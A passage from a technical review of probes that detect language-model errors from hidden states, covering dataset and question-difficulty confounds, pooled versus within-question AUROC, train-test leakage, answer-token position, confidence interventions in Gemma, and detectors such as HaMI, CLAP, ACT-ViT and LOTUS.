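A probe that reads only the prompt can also score well by picking up which dataset a question comes from. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four sets of medical questions combined. The probes read the activity of individual neurons at or just after the end of the prompt, and scored 0.77 to 0.86. One of the models, Meditron-7B, has an error rate of 5% on one dataset and 74% on another. By the published counts, a detector given only the dataset each question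 came from would score 0.77 for Meditron, compared with 0.80 for the probe. On each of the two sets of medical exam questions separately, Meditron's probe scores only 0.61 and 0.58.

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a predictor that knew only which dataset each example came from would score just 0.67. The probe scores 0.86 on the pooled datasets and at least 0.79 on each one separately. So two probes built the same way can have similar pooled scores for very different reasons.

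A text-only baseline is an easy way to catch such cases. *PARALLAX* (2026) includes one in its checks on detectors with an AUROC above 0.85, and treats a gap of less than 0.05 between detector and baseline as a sign of a possible artefact. The cut-off is a rule of thumb, because a probe can match a text classifier while using different information, and a lead of 0.06 can still come mostly from question difficulty.

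### Detectability before the first output token

The best place to read might even be the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report in *Detection Without Correction* that errors are most detectable there in models above about one billion parameters. They gave 500 TriviaQA questions to seven models and trained probes at position 0, after the prompt but before any output, and at each of the first four positions of the response. They divided the questions into five folds, tested on each in turn, and used a paired t-test to compare the five AUROC values at position 0 with those at position 4.

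| Model | Parameters | AUROC at position 0 | AUROC at position 4 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.864 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.596 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.680 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.054 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.989 |
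| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.038 |

Two of the seven p-values are below 0.05. Roy and colleagues did not correct them for multiple tests because, they argue, the models represent distinct phenomena. Neither result would remain significant under the Holm–Bonferroni correction, although they say Pythia-1.4B would. That method first compares the smallest p-value, here 0.012, with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, which is 0.0071 for seven tests. Pythia-1.4B would remain significant only if the correction covered just the four models above one billion parameters, which would raise the threshold to 0.0125.

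Even the uncorrected p-values are probably too small, because the t-test treats the folds as independent although their probes share most of their training questions. Pythia-6.9B, one of the two largest models, shows no difference.

There is also a discrepancy in Roy and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B. They give the best AUROC over positions 0 to 4 as 0.671, but the AUROC at position 0 as 0.630. Either another position in that range scores higher, and the peak is not at position 0, or the two figures come from different procedures. Roy and colleagues do not explain which.

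These results are consistent with the peak at the exact answer tokens. Position 4 is a fixed distance into the response, and the model may not have reached its answer by then or may already have moved past it. A comparison that stops at position 4 could easily include the early dip in Orgad and colleagues' heatmap and miss the peak that follows. The early signal is still useful for deciding whether to let a model answer at all. Roy and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, after finding that simple output confidence detects errors better in their larger models.

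### One score for every answer

A probe at the end of the question receives the same input whichever answer the model goes on to give. It therefore gives every answer to that question the same score, however it is trained.

Pooled AUROC can hide this completely. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten sampled answers to each. On the easy question, nine answers are correct and one is wrong. On the hard question, one is correct and nine are wrong. Suppose that a probe scores every answer to the hard question as more suspect than every answer to the easy one. There are ten wrong and ten correct answers in all, which makes 100 pairs:

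| Wrong answer comes from | Correct answer comes from | Number of pairs | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard question | easy question | 9 × 9 = 81 | wrong answer ranks as more suspect | 81 |
| hard question | hard question | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| easy question | easy question | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| easy question | hard question | 1 × 1 = 1 | correct answer ranks as more suspect | 0 |

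The pooled AUROC is $90/100 = 0.90$, which is excellent. The within-question AUROC uses only the 18 pairs in the two middle rows, all of which are ties, so it is $9/18 = 0.50$, no better than chance.

As the number of questions grows, same-question pairs become a tiny share of the pairs in the pooled figure. For example, 1,000 questions with five correct and five wrong answers each give 5,000 × 5,000 = 25 million pairs, of which only 25,000, or 0.1%, compare answers to the same question. A study that records one answer per question has no such pairs. This is the case for Orgad and colleagues' main comparisons of token position, and for the experiments of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues and of Roy and colleagues. Their AUROC values measure how well a probe separates questions the model gets wrong from questions it gets right.

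An estimate of the question's difficulty is often what a user needs. Someone who receives a single answer wants to know whether to trust it, and difficulty is a legitimate reason for doubt. The distinction between a difficult question and a flawed answer matters when the task is to choose among several answers, and when a researcher takes a high score as proof that the probe has detected something wrong with the answer itself.

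### Difficulty in probes that read the answer

Moving the probe to a later token doesn't remove the problem, because hidden states at the answer can also contain information about the question. In Orgad and colleagues' averages, the end-of-question probe's AUROC margin above chance is between 61% and 75% of the margin at the last exact answer token. These percentages aren't the share due to difficulty, because AUROC can't be split up that way, but the later probe could get much of its score in the same way as the earlier one. Even the later probe's lead might come partly from hidden states that indicate the question's difficulty more clearly once the model has tried to answer it.

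Several answers per question are needed to separate the two. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, generated ten for each and reported both kinds of AUROC for three detectors: HARP, ACT-ViT and their own, LOTUS. All three are trained on hidden states from many tokens of the answer. Their within-question AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_q \sum_{i \in W_q} \sum_{j \in C_q} \big( \mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j] \big)}{\sum_q |W_q|\,|C_q|},$$

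where $W_q$ and $C_q$ are the wrong and correct answers to question $q$. Questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong drop out. Because the formula counts pairs, a question with five answers of each kind contributes 25 and one with a nine-to-one split contributes nine. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* instead computes an AUROC for each question and gives every question equal weight, so the two versions can differ on the same data.

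Each cell below gives the pooled score, then the within-question score.

| Model and dataset | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 0.78 → 0.68 | 0.85 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.82 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.80 → 0.68 | 0.89 → 0.84 | 0.89 → 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TyDiQA-GP | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.88 → 0.88 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.81 |

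On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every detector's within-question score is lower than its pooled score, and HARP's drops the most. On TyDiQA-GP, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, the two scores are nearly equal. The effect of question difficulty on a pooled score therefore depends on both the detector and the dataset, so subtracting a fixed amount will not correct for it. All the within-question scores are well above 0.50, so these detectors respond to differences between answers to the same question.

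However, the two scores come from different sets of answers. Sharma and colleagues' test sets include every question that the model never answered correctly. Those questions count towards the pooled score, which a detector can raise by recognising them, but not towards the within-question score. Including them may explain part of the drop on TruthfulQA.

A probe may also use shortcuts to score well when comparing responses to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a probe on the first 48 tokens of a response, before the model has stated its answer. The probe scores the correct response higher than an incorrect one to the same question in 74% of pairs. Question difficulty cannot explain this, because both responses are to the same question. But a classifier that only counts words in those 48 tokens does about as well.

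The probe's accuracy appears to depend partly on when a response states its answer. In a second set of 237 pairs, the incorrect response usually states its answer first. The probe picks the correct response in 76% of the pairs where that happens and in 52% of the rest. It may have learned to recognise openings that lead to a hasty answer. That would help it predict errors whether or not the model represents its answer as true or false.

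### The same questions in training and test

Sampling several answers per question also creates a new way to overstate a detector's accuracy. Suppose a researcher pools all the answers and randomly assigns 75% to training and 25% to testing. A question with ten answers will then have answers on both sides with probability

$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 0.944.$$

Sharma and colleagues found that between 92.6% and 95.7% of the questions a model could sometimes answer appeared in both the training and test sets. The test answers are new, but the detector has already trained on other answers to the same questions, so it can memorise which questions tend to produce errors instead of learning what an error looks like. A probe at the end of the question would be tested on exact copies of the hidden states in its training set.

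HARP's released code divides the data in this way, and ACT-ViT's does something similar. Sharma and colleagues ran all three detectors with both kinds of split, keeping the answers and labels fixed. Splitting by answer raised the pooled AUROC every time, by less than 0.01 for ACT-ViT on TriviaQA and by 0.13 for HARP on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. It can also change which detector wins, as the results on TyDiQA-GP show:

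| Detector | Qwen, split by question | Qwen, split by answer | LLaMA, split by question | LLaMA, split by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| LOTUS | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

For both models, ACT-ViT beats HARP when the test questions are new, but HARP does better when the test questions also appear in the training set. The two splits give almost the same training and test set sizes, so a reader can't tell from the sizes which split a study used. Keeping all the answers to a question in the same set prevents this leak, though a detector can still gain pooled AUROC by detecting that a new question is hard.

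## Why would the answer tokens carry the signal?

The last exact answer token is the first position where the model can use both the question and its complete answer, so the layers could compute there whether Hartford fits the question and store the result in the hidden state. But the end-of-sequence token has access to the same information, and probes usually do worse there.

Some researchers have looked for an explanation by removing parts of the input and observing how a probe's output changes. Others have altered the model's hidden states and observed how its judgement of its own answer changes.

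### Removing the question

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo and colleagues studied 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, the last of which has many obscure entities. For each dataset, they trained probes on 2,000 examples and tested them on another 2,000. They also had GPT-4o mark the exact question tokens, which name the subject and the property being asked about ("Connecticut" and "capital" in the running example).

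They began with a saliency analysis, which estimates how much the probe's loss depends on each attention link. If $A^l(i,j)$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ in layer $l$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the saliency is

$$S^l(i,j) = \left| A^l(i,j)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A^l(i,j)} \right|.$$

This approximates how much the loss would change if the attention weight became zero. The values for links from the question to the answer have two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. Luo and colleagues took this as a hint that the probe relies on the question for some answers but not others.

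The peak near zero has another possible source. If $p$ is the probe's estimate that an answer is wrong, $y$ the true label and $u$ the weighted sum from which the probe computes $p$, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = (p-y)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial A}.$$

When the probe is confidently right, $p-y$ is close to zero, and so is the saliency, even if the probe relies heavily on the question. The two peaks may therefore partly separate easy cases from hard ones.

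Attention knockout tests this more directly. For a probe at layer $k$, Luo and colleagues block all later tokens from attending to the exact question tokens in layers 1 to $k$. The text stays the same, but "Hart" and "ford" can no longer use information from "Connecticut" or "capital" in the question. They call an answer question-anchored if the knockout flips the probe's prediction between "correct" and "wrong", and answer-anchored if it does not. The probe's probabilities shifted substantially for question-anchored answers and barely moved for answer-anchored ones. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens had much less effect on both groups.

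Luo and colleagues next took only answers that were originally correct and replaced the exact question tokens with those from another question. If "Connecticut" becomes "Ohio", the answer "Hartford" becomes wrong, and a probe that relies on the match between question and answer should change its prediction. Predictions flipped significantly more often for question-anchored answers. In both groups, replacing the subject flipped more predictions than replacing random tokens.

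Finally, they gave the model its response without the question. The probabilities again changed a lot for question-anchored answers and little for answer-anchored ones, so the response alone is enough for the probe to classify the second group. However, a response can restate the question. "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" includes both the subject and the property from the question. Luo and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so some answer-anchored predictions may still depend on a comparison between question and answer.

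### How much follows from the sorting rule

Part of the split under attention knockout follows from how the groups are defined. A verdict flips only if the probability crosses 0.5, so every question-anchored answer must show some change. The classification also depends on how close the original probability was to 0.5, not only on reliance on the question. An answer whose probability moves from 0.55 to 0.45 counts as question-anchored, while one that moves from 0.95 to 0.60 counts as answer-anchored. Probabilities in the answer-anchored group barely move, which is informative because the rule does not guarantee it.

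The replacement and answer-only tests use new interventions, and their results don't follow from the definition alone. But answers near the threshold are likely to flip under any disturbance, and the answer-only run removes much the same information as the knockout.

Question-anchored answers are more often correct than answer-anchored ones, and on PopQA they tend to concern better-known entities. Luo and colleagues conclude that the truthfulness signal depends on the question when the model has learned the fact, and on the answer alone when it hasn't.

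The sorting rule could also produce this pattern without two pathways. If disturbing the question made the probe classify every answer as wrong, answers it had classified as correct would flip and become question-anchored, and those it had classified as wrong would become answer-anchored. If half of all answers are correct, and the probe is right about 80% of each kind, then 80% of the question-anchored group would be correct, compared with 20% of the other group. The question-anchored group would also involve more popular entities, because models do better on those. The same assumption would explain the replacement test, since correct answers that the probe had already misclassified as wrong could not flip. Comparing the groups only among answers with the same original classification would show whether this explanation is right, but the published comparisons don't separate answers this way.

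Luo and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict an answer's group from unaltered hidden states, with AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 for three models. They describe this as self-awareness, but it is weak evidence for that, because a classifier could score well just by reproducing the probe's original prediction.

Using the groups to detect errors provides better evidence. Luo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each group and used the group classifier to weight their outputs. For Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, this raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04 over a single probe on all four datasets. Two ordinary probes gained at most 0.02 over a single probe and sometimes did slightly worse. The groups therefore differ in a way that matters for detection, although the difference could be in difficulty or popularity rather than pathway.

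### Rare answers, plausible answers and recall

A probe that classifies an answer without any information about the question cannot be checking whether Hartford is the capital of Connecticut. It may instead detect a property of the answer that often accompanies errors, such as an obscure name. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) warns that probes may identify any sentence property that correlates with truth in the training data, such as whether people commonly believe the sentence. The link between answer-anchored cases and obscure entities fits this explanation.

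But treating rare answers as wrong would often fail. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) finds that models' wrong answers often name entities that are more popular than the right ones, or closely tied to the entity in the question. For example, a model may name a film's producer instead of its director. A probe could still learn that an unusually common name suggests a guess, so either high or low popularity could be a cue that an answer is wrong.

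*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses prompts in which earlier examples make the false answer more probable than the true one. This could separate truth from likelihood, because a probe that tracks likelihood should rank the false answer above the true one. Running this test separately on question-anchored and answer-anchored cases would show whether either signal only measures how probable the answer is.

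Models themselves can judge more than rarity. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B whether given answers to 1,929 trivia questions were correct. The questions stayed the same while the type of wrong answer changed:

| Wrong answer | Share the model accepted as correct |
|---|---|
| The model's own error | 59% |
| Plausible alternative | 31% |
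| Same topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| Unrelated to the question | 2% |

The model accepted at least 97% of correct answers in every condition. An unrelated answer may be a very common name, so the model must be rejecting it largely because it doesn't fit the question. But this judgement is least reliable for the model's own errors, which are the errors a probe has to find.

A signal that relies on the question doesn't necessarily track truth, either. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They blocked attention to the subject, which is "Barack Obama" in this prompt, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. For example,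 "Chicago" is an associated error here, because Obama and Chicago are often mentioned together.

For Llama, a probe on the prompt's last token separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for associated errors was only 0.69. The figures for Mistral were 0.92 and 0.63. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. They assigned the labels by blocking attention, which partly builds in the difference in attention flow between the groups but doesn't determine how well a probe will do. A more important limitation is that they read the hidden state before the model had produced any of the answer, so a better signal could still appear at an answer token such as "Chicago".

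A probe might also track the model's commitment to an answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-7B, then left it unchanged while the user replied. The probe's output moved with the answer the model kept. This evidence is correlational because the study did not alter any hidden states.

### Tracing stated confidence back to the answer

Experiments that alter hidden states can show whether the model uses the information at a given position. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) did this for the confidence that Gemma 3 27B states about its trivia answers. The prompt contained the question, the model's earlier answer, a newline and then a request to rate confidence. The newline comes before the request, so any confidence signal in its hidden state must have formed without the request.

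A confidence vector was computed by subtracting the average hidden state for 25 low-confidence answers from the average for 25 high-confidence ones. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply represent correctness. Adding it to the hidden state at the last answer token or the newline raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. Neither worked at the token before the answer, the first answer token or the token after the newline.

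Replacing the answer's embeddings with averages reduced stated confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the newline's original hidden state at layer 25 of 62 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, but restoring the next token's hidden state recovered none.

Kumaran and colleagues also swapped the newline's hidden state between questions, to test whether it held only a copy of the answer. When they put the state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the model stated lower confidence, and the reverse swap raised its stated confidence. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence. This is good evidence that the newline holds information about confidence, because a copy of another question's answer would not explain the direction of the change.

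The information appears to come from the answer tokens. Preventing all later tokens from attending to the last answer token changed 50% of the ratings, but only 20% changed when the newline alone could still attend to it. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, so the signal reflects more than how probable the answer was.

Some results were less clear. Blocking attention from the token just before the rating to the newline had no effect with the full prompt, possibly because the information could travel through the many tokens in between. With a shorter prompt, the same block changed about 21% of ratings. In Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before answering, restoring the newline's state recovered confidence, but erasing it had no effect. Probes detected confidence information throughout the reasoning,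 especially at the end, so when a model reasons at length, the signal may be present well before the final answer.

The token before the answer can also be informative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that hidden states at this token explained 39% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found only about 20% at that position, compared with about 75% at the newline. The gap between 39% and 20% may come from the task, because the 2026 study listed the answer options in the prompt, so the model could start to evaluate them before choosing one.

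Stated confidence predicts errors imperfectly, with an AUROC of 0.71 in the main Gemma experiment. The model may also distort the signal before the output. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence in two three-billion-parameter models to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. A probe at the answer tokens could therefore detect a signal that the stated rating conveys poorly.

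### Changing the model's judgement of its answer

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues ran similar tests on error detection. They showed Gemma its own answer, followed by a newline and a request to say whether the answer was correct. They measured its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones as

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of correct answers the model accepts, $F$ the share of wrong answers it accepts, and $z$ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A value of zero means that the model cannot tell them apart. The researchers replaced the answer's embeddings with averages in 1,000 trials, then restored one hidden state at a time:

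| Condition | Layer with the best recovery | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Answer intact | – | 1.17 |
| Answer replaced, nothing restored | – | 0.09 |
| Last answer token restored | 15 | 1.23 |
| Newline restored | 30 | 0.89 |
| Token after the newline restored | none | about 0.09 |
| Last token of the prompt restored | 35 | 1.25 |

Restoring the last answer token brings error detection back completely, and restoring the newline brings back about 74% of it. As Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge, the answer-token result is harder to interpret because restoring that token also restores information about which answer was given, and the model might then evaluate that answer at another position. The newline is not part of the answer, so it gives clearer evidence of an evaluation.

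Erasing the newline's hidden state alone had no effect at any layer. Erasing the last answer token's state at layer 22 reduced $d'$ from about 1.20 to −0.21. At layer 27, $d'$ was 0.82 after erasing the answer token's state alone and 0.31 after erasing both. The newline therefore seems to hold a partial backup of the information at the answer token. The main findings also held for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Probes could also predict the model's verdict from the tokens after the newline, even though restoring those tokens did not help the model. A high AUROC at a position therefore does not prove that the model forms or uses its judgement there.

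The probes in this study predicted the model's verdict, not whether the answer was correct. At the newline, their scores correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and at 0.46 with correctness. In the main experiment, Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers, so the interventions trace a judgement that misses most errors. An error probe trained on correctness may rely on that judgement, on other cues that the model doesn't use, or on both.

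Attempts to correct errors by steering have been less successful. Roy and colleagues added their probe's direction to the hidden states of seven models at six strengths, and none of the wrong answers became correct. But they intervened at a single layer, and before the answer began, so we can infer little from this result about the answer tokens. Correction is also a harder test than detection, because one direction shared by all questions cannot supply the right name for each.

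The interventions on Gemma offer a possible reason probes do worse at the end of a long response. The model may evaluate its answer at or just after the answer tokens, and later tokens may receive only part of the result. This would also fit the strong probe scores at the token after the answer. But Gemma's answers were usually one to three tokens long and came just before a newline, so these experiments don't show how the signal changes over the rest of a long response.

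## How can the right token be found when nobody marks the answer?

A detector in everyday use has no reference answer, so it can't search the response for "Hartford". It could ask a language model to extract the answer, but that adds a model call for every response, and any extraction error becomes a detection error. The detector could instead use the last generated token, which is easy to find and always comes after the answer, but Orgad and colleagues found that probes usually do worse there than at the exact answer tokens.

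### What goes wrong at the end of a response

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* attributes much of this loss to text that the model writes after its answer. The paper's examples all come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Sometimes the model contradicts itself. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, it begins with "No", then writes that both are American and ends with "So the answer is yes". Sometimes it adds material the question didn't ask for. When asked when the author of four vampire romances was born, it gives Anne Rice's date of birth, names one of her series and stops partway through a sentence about the first book. It can also repeat itself. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, it answers "The Ozark Mountains", then writes twice that the station is in the Ozark Mountains and stops at the word "of".

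In each case, the last token can attend to the original answer, but its hidden state must also help the model predict the next word. At "of", the model is predicting how a phrase about Missouri continues. That may leave less of the hidden state for information about whether the answer was right.

The experiments also made such endings more common. The prompts asked for the briefest possible answer, and the study limited every answer to 30 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often reached this limit, so its last generated token was the thirtieth token of an unfinished output rather than an end-of-sequence token. Mistral-7B-Instruct usually produced an end-of-sequence token soon after its first sentence.

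A higher limit might have let Llama finish properly or drift for longer, so the size of the problem in this study depends partly on an arbitrary setting. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Orgad and colleagues set no limit on length and still found a weaker signal at the end.

### Stopping at the first sentence

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* uses first-sentence truncation to choose the token. A short program finds the first full stop that ends a sentence in the response, skipping those in decimals, ellipses, initials and abbreviations such as "Dr.". The probe then reads the last token of that sentence. This method needs no training, reference answer or second model.

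The rule only approximates the position of the answer. If the 20-token Hartford response is a single sentence, the rule selects the full stop at token 19, twelve tokens after "ford". Truncation removes later sentences but not the rest of the sentence that contains the answer.

The study trained small neural networks on hidden states from five question-answering datasets, with 9,000 training examples for each. These are the mean AUROC values:

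| Model | Last generated token | End of first sentence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gain ranges from 0.05 on HotpotQA to 0.25 on SQuAD. Mistral has little to gain because its last token is usually close to the end of its first sentence.

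The two instruction-tuned models differ by 0.13 at the last generated token but are almost equal at the end of the first sentence. Most of the difference at the last token comes from where the models stop writing. Someone who probed only that token might wrongly conclude that Mistral's errors are much easier to detect than Llama's.

These figures use the study's own rule for choosing a layer. Choosing the layer by validation loss instead gives almost the same gains (0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.02 for Mistral), so the layer rule doesn't explain them. Truncation also raised the scores of every other detector in the study, including the sampling baselines.

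Truncating a response can change whether it is correct. In the Derrickson example, the first sentence is "No", which is wrong, but the full response ends with the right answer. The study doesn't specify whether it graded responses again after truncating them. If it did, the two columns for each model use different labels, and part of the gain could come from removing responses that are hard to grade. If it didn't, the probe sometimes had to predict whether an answer the model gave later was correct.

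The rule also assumes that the answer comes first, which is often false when a model reasons before answering. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) quote a response from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a question about Dante's *Inferno*. The model discusses the circles of hell, concludes "so the answer is no", and then adds three sentences that partly question this conclusion. The answer falls between the end of the first sentence and the last token, so neither is the right position to probe.

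That response comes from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. Every detector that Suresh and colleagues trained on this model's internal states scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on StrategyQA, which is close to chance. Their hidden-state probes for two older models, Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, scored 0.80 to 0.84 on the same dataset. Text after the answer might explain this model's low scores, but the researchers did not test this.

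### Training the detector to select tokens

Niu and colleagues replace the fixed rule with a learned one. Their method, HaMI, uses multiple-instance learning, a technique for data that has labels for groups of items but not for the items themselves. Each response is a group of tokens, labeled only as correct or wrong. They assume that a wrong response contains a few tokens that reveal the error and that a correct response contains none.

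HaMI first uses a small two-layer network $f$ to score the hidden state of every token at one layer. For a response of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $k$ highest scores, where

$$k = \lfloor 0.1\,n \rfloor + 1,$$

and averages them to get the score for the response. Writing $\bar f_{\text{wrong}}$ and $\bar f_{\text{correct}}$ for these averages in a wrong and a correct response, training minimises

$$1 - \bar f_{\text{wrong}} + \bar f_{\text{correct}} + \big(f(h_i) - f(h_{i-1})\big)^2.$$

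The last term penalises sudden jumps between neighbouring tokens.

For a 20-token response, $k$ is 3. The three highest scores belong to the tokens that look most like errors, wherever they occur in the response. Training raises these scores if the model names New Haven and lowers them if it names Hartford. Over about 1,900 training responses, the network learns which kinds of token separate wrong responses from correct ones, even though nobody has marked the answer tokens.

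Niu and colleagues compared HaMI with Azaria and Mitchell's probe at the last generated token. The table gives the mean AUROC over TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical question set BioASQ.

| Model | Probe at last token | HaMI, one response | HaMI with repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

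With one response, HaMI beats the last-token probe in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. But the average gain for the two smaller models is only 0.01 to 0.02, and each test set has only about 400 answers. The 0.04 gain for the largest model comes mostly from SQuAD and BioASQ. The two detectors also use different networks, so token selection may not account for all of the difference.

The default version samples several answers and multiplies each hidden state by a factor that depends on how much they agree. For this kind of method, Niu and colleagues generated six answers per question and needed another model to judge which answers meant the same thing. For the two smaller models, this scaling raises the AUROC more than token selection does.

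A variant that uses less compute scales the hidden states by the average token log-probability of a single response. On TriviaQA and SQuAD with the two smaller models, it raises the mean AUROC by 0.013, compared with 0.033 for repeated samples.

Default HaMI also did 7% to 9% better than the last-token probe when Niu and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. But the repeated samples may explain this gain too, so it isn't clear evidence that learned token selection transfers well.

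### Attention across layers or tokens

CLAP, the detector from Suresh and colleagues, uses every layer, so nobody has to choose one, but it still reads from a fixed token position. It takes the hidden states from all layers at the point where the model generates its end-of-sequence token, shrinks each one to 128 numbers, and passes them in layer order to a small transformer. The transformer can weight the layers differently for each response. It collects the result in a learned vector at the start of the sequence, which a linear classifier turns into a prediction.

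CLAP takes all its inputs from the end of a response, so it cannot avoid noise there. When both were trained on one response per question, CLAP scored 0.001 to 0.025 higher than a linear probe on the last layer, averaged over datasets, across the five models tested. This lead is modest, and probes on the last layer often do worse than probes on the middle ones.

Attention isn't clearly necessary either. Suresh and colleagues also joined the shrunken states of all layers into one long vector and trained a linear classifier on it. For Llama-7B, the classifier scored 0.827 on TriviaQA and 0.870 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.820 and 0.866 for CLAP. On questions about which country a city is in, CLAP did slightly better, but all the scores were between 0.54 and 0.58.

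The same kind of attention can work across tokens instead. For one layer, it computes

$$\bar h = \sum_t a_t h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}},$$

where $q$ is a vector that the detector learns. Tokens whose hidden states align with $q$ get more weight, so the detector can learn to concentrate on the answer.

Suresh and colleagues compared the two approaches on Gemma-2B, with token attention limited to the last 20 tokens. On TriviaQA, the dataset both detectors were trained on, attention across tokens scored 0.777 and CLAP scored 0.763. On the city questions, CLAP scored 0.790 and attention across tokens scored 0.723, with standard deviations of about 0.04. Choosing among tokens may therefore help on questions like those in training but transfer poorly to new ones, though results from one small model and one pair of datasets can't establish that.

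Loading every token's hidden states also took so much memory that the researchers had to cut the training set from 5,000 examples to 2,000.

### Treating the hidden states as an image

A detector can also use many tokens and layers at once. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) criticise ordinary probes for using isolated pairs of layer and token. Their detector, ACT-ViT, arranges all the hidden states in a grid, with layers along one side and tokens along the other, and treats the grid like an image. Each cell is like a pixel, but it holds a hidden state of several thousand numbers instead of three colour values. The detector is a Vision Transformer, a network originally designed to classify images by combining information from different patches.

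Responses differ in length, so ACT-ViT first shrinks each grid to a standard size. According to Sharma and colleagues, the released code does this by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value of each activation dimension within a region of the grid. The default size is 8 layers by 100 token positions. Sharma and colleagues used 20 positions because their responses were short.

ACT-ViT keeps the rough order of the tokens, so it could learn that a pattern matters more near the start of a response than near the end. Nobody has to choose a token in advance, but the detector has to learn from far more input, much of which may be irrelevant.

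### Maxima and quantiles over tokens

LOTUS, which Sharma and colleagues developed, takes the largest value of each number in the hidden state over all the tokens of a response, so token order doesn't matter. If one of those numbers is 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1 at four successive tokens, its maximum is 3.0 wherever the spike occurs. If the response continues for another 16 tokens with a value of 0.1, the average falls from 0.85 to 0.25, but the maximum stays at 3.0. The maximum can therefore preserve a brief signal at an answer token even when nobody has located that token.

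A single unusual token can also determine the maximum, so LOTUS records the 95th and 5th percentiles over tokens as well. It then computes the same two percentiles for the change in each number from one layer to the next. It uses nine layers from the middle and later part of the model.

The result is a set of large tables with one row per layer. LOTUS compresses each table $X$ into a much smaller one:

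$$G = U_L^{\top} X\, U_F.$$

The matrix $U_L$ combines the nine rows into five, and $U_F$ combines thousands of columns into 64. LOTUS fits both matrices to keep as much of the variation among training responses as possible, without using correctness labels. The table of changes between layers has eight rows, which become four. In total, each response becomes 896 numbers, and a random forest of 200 decision trees uses them to predict whether the response is wrong.

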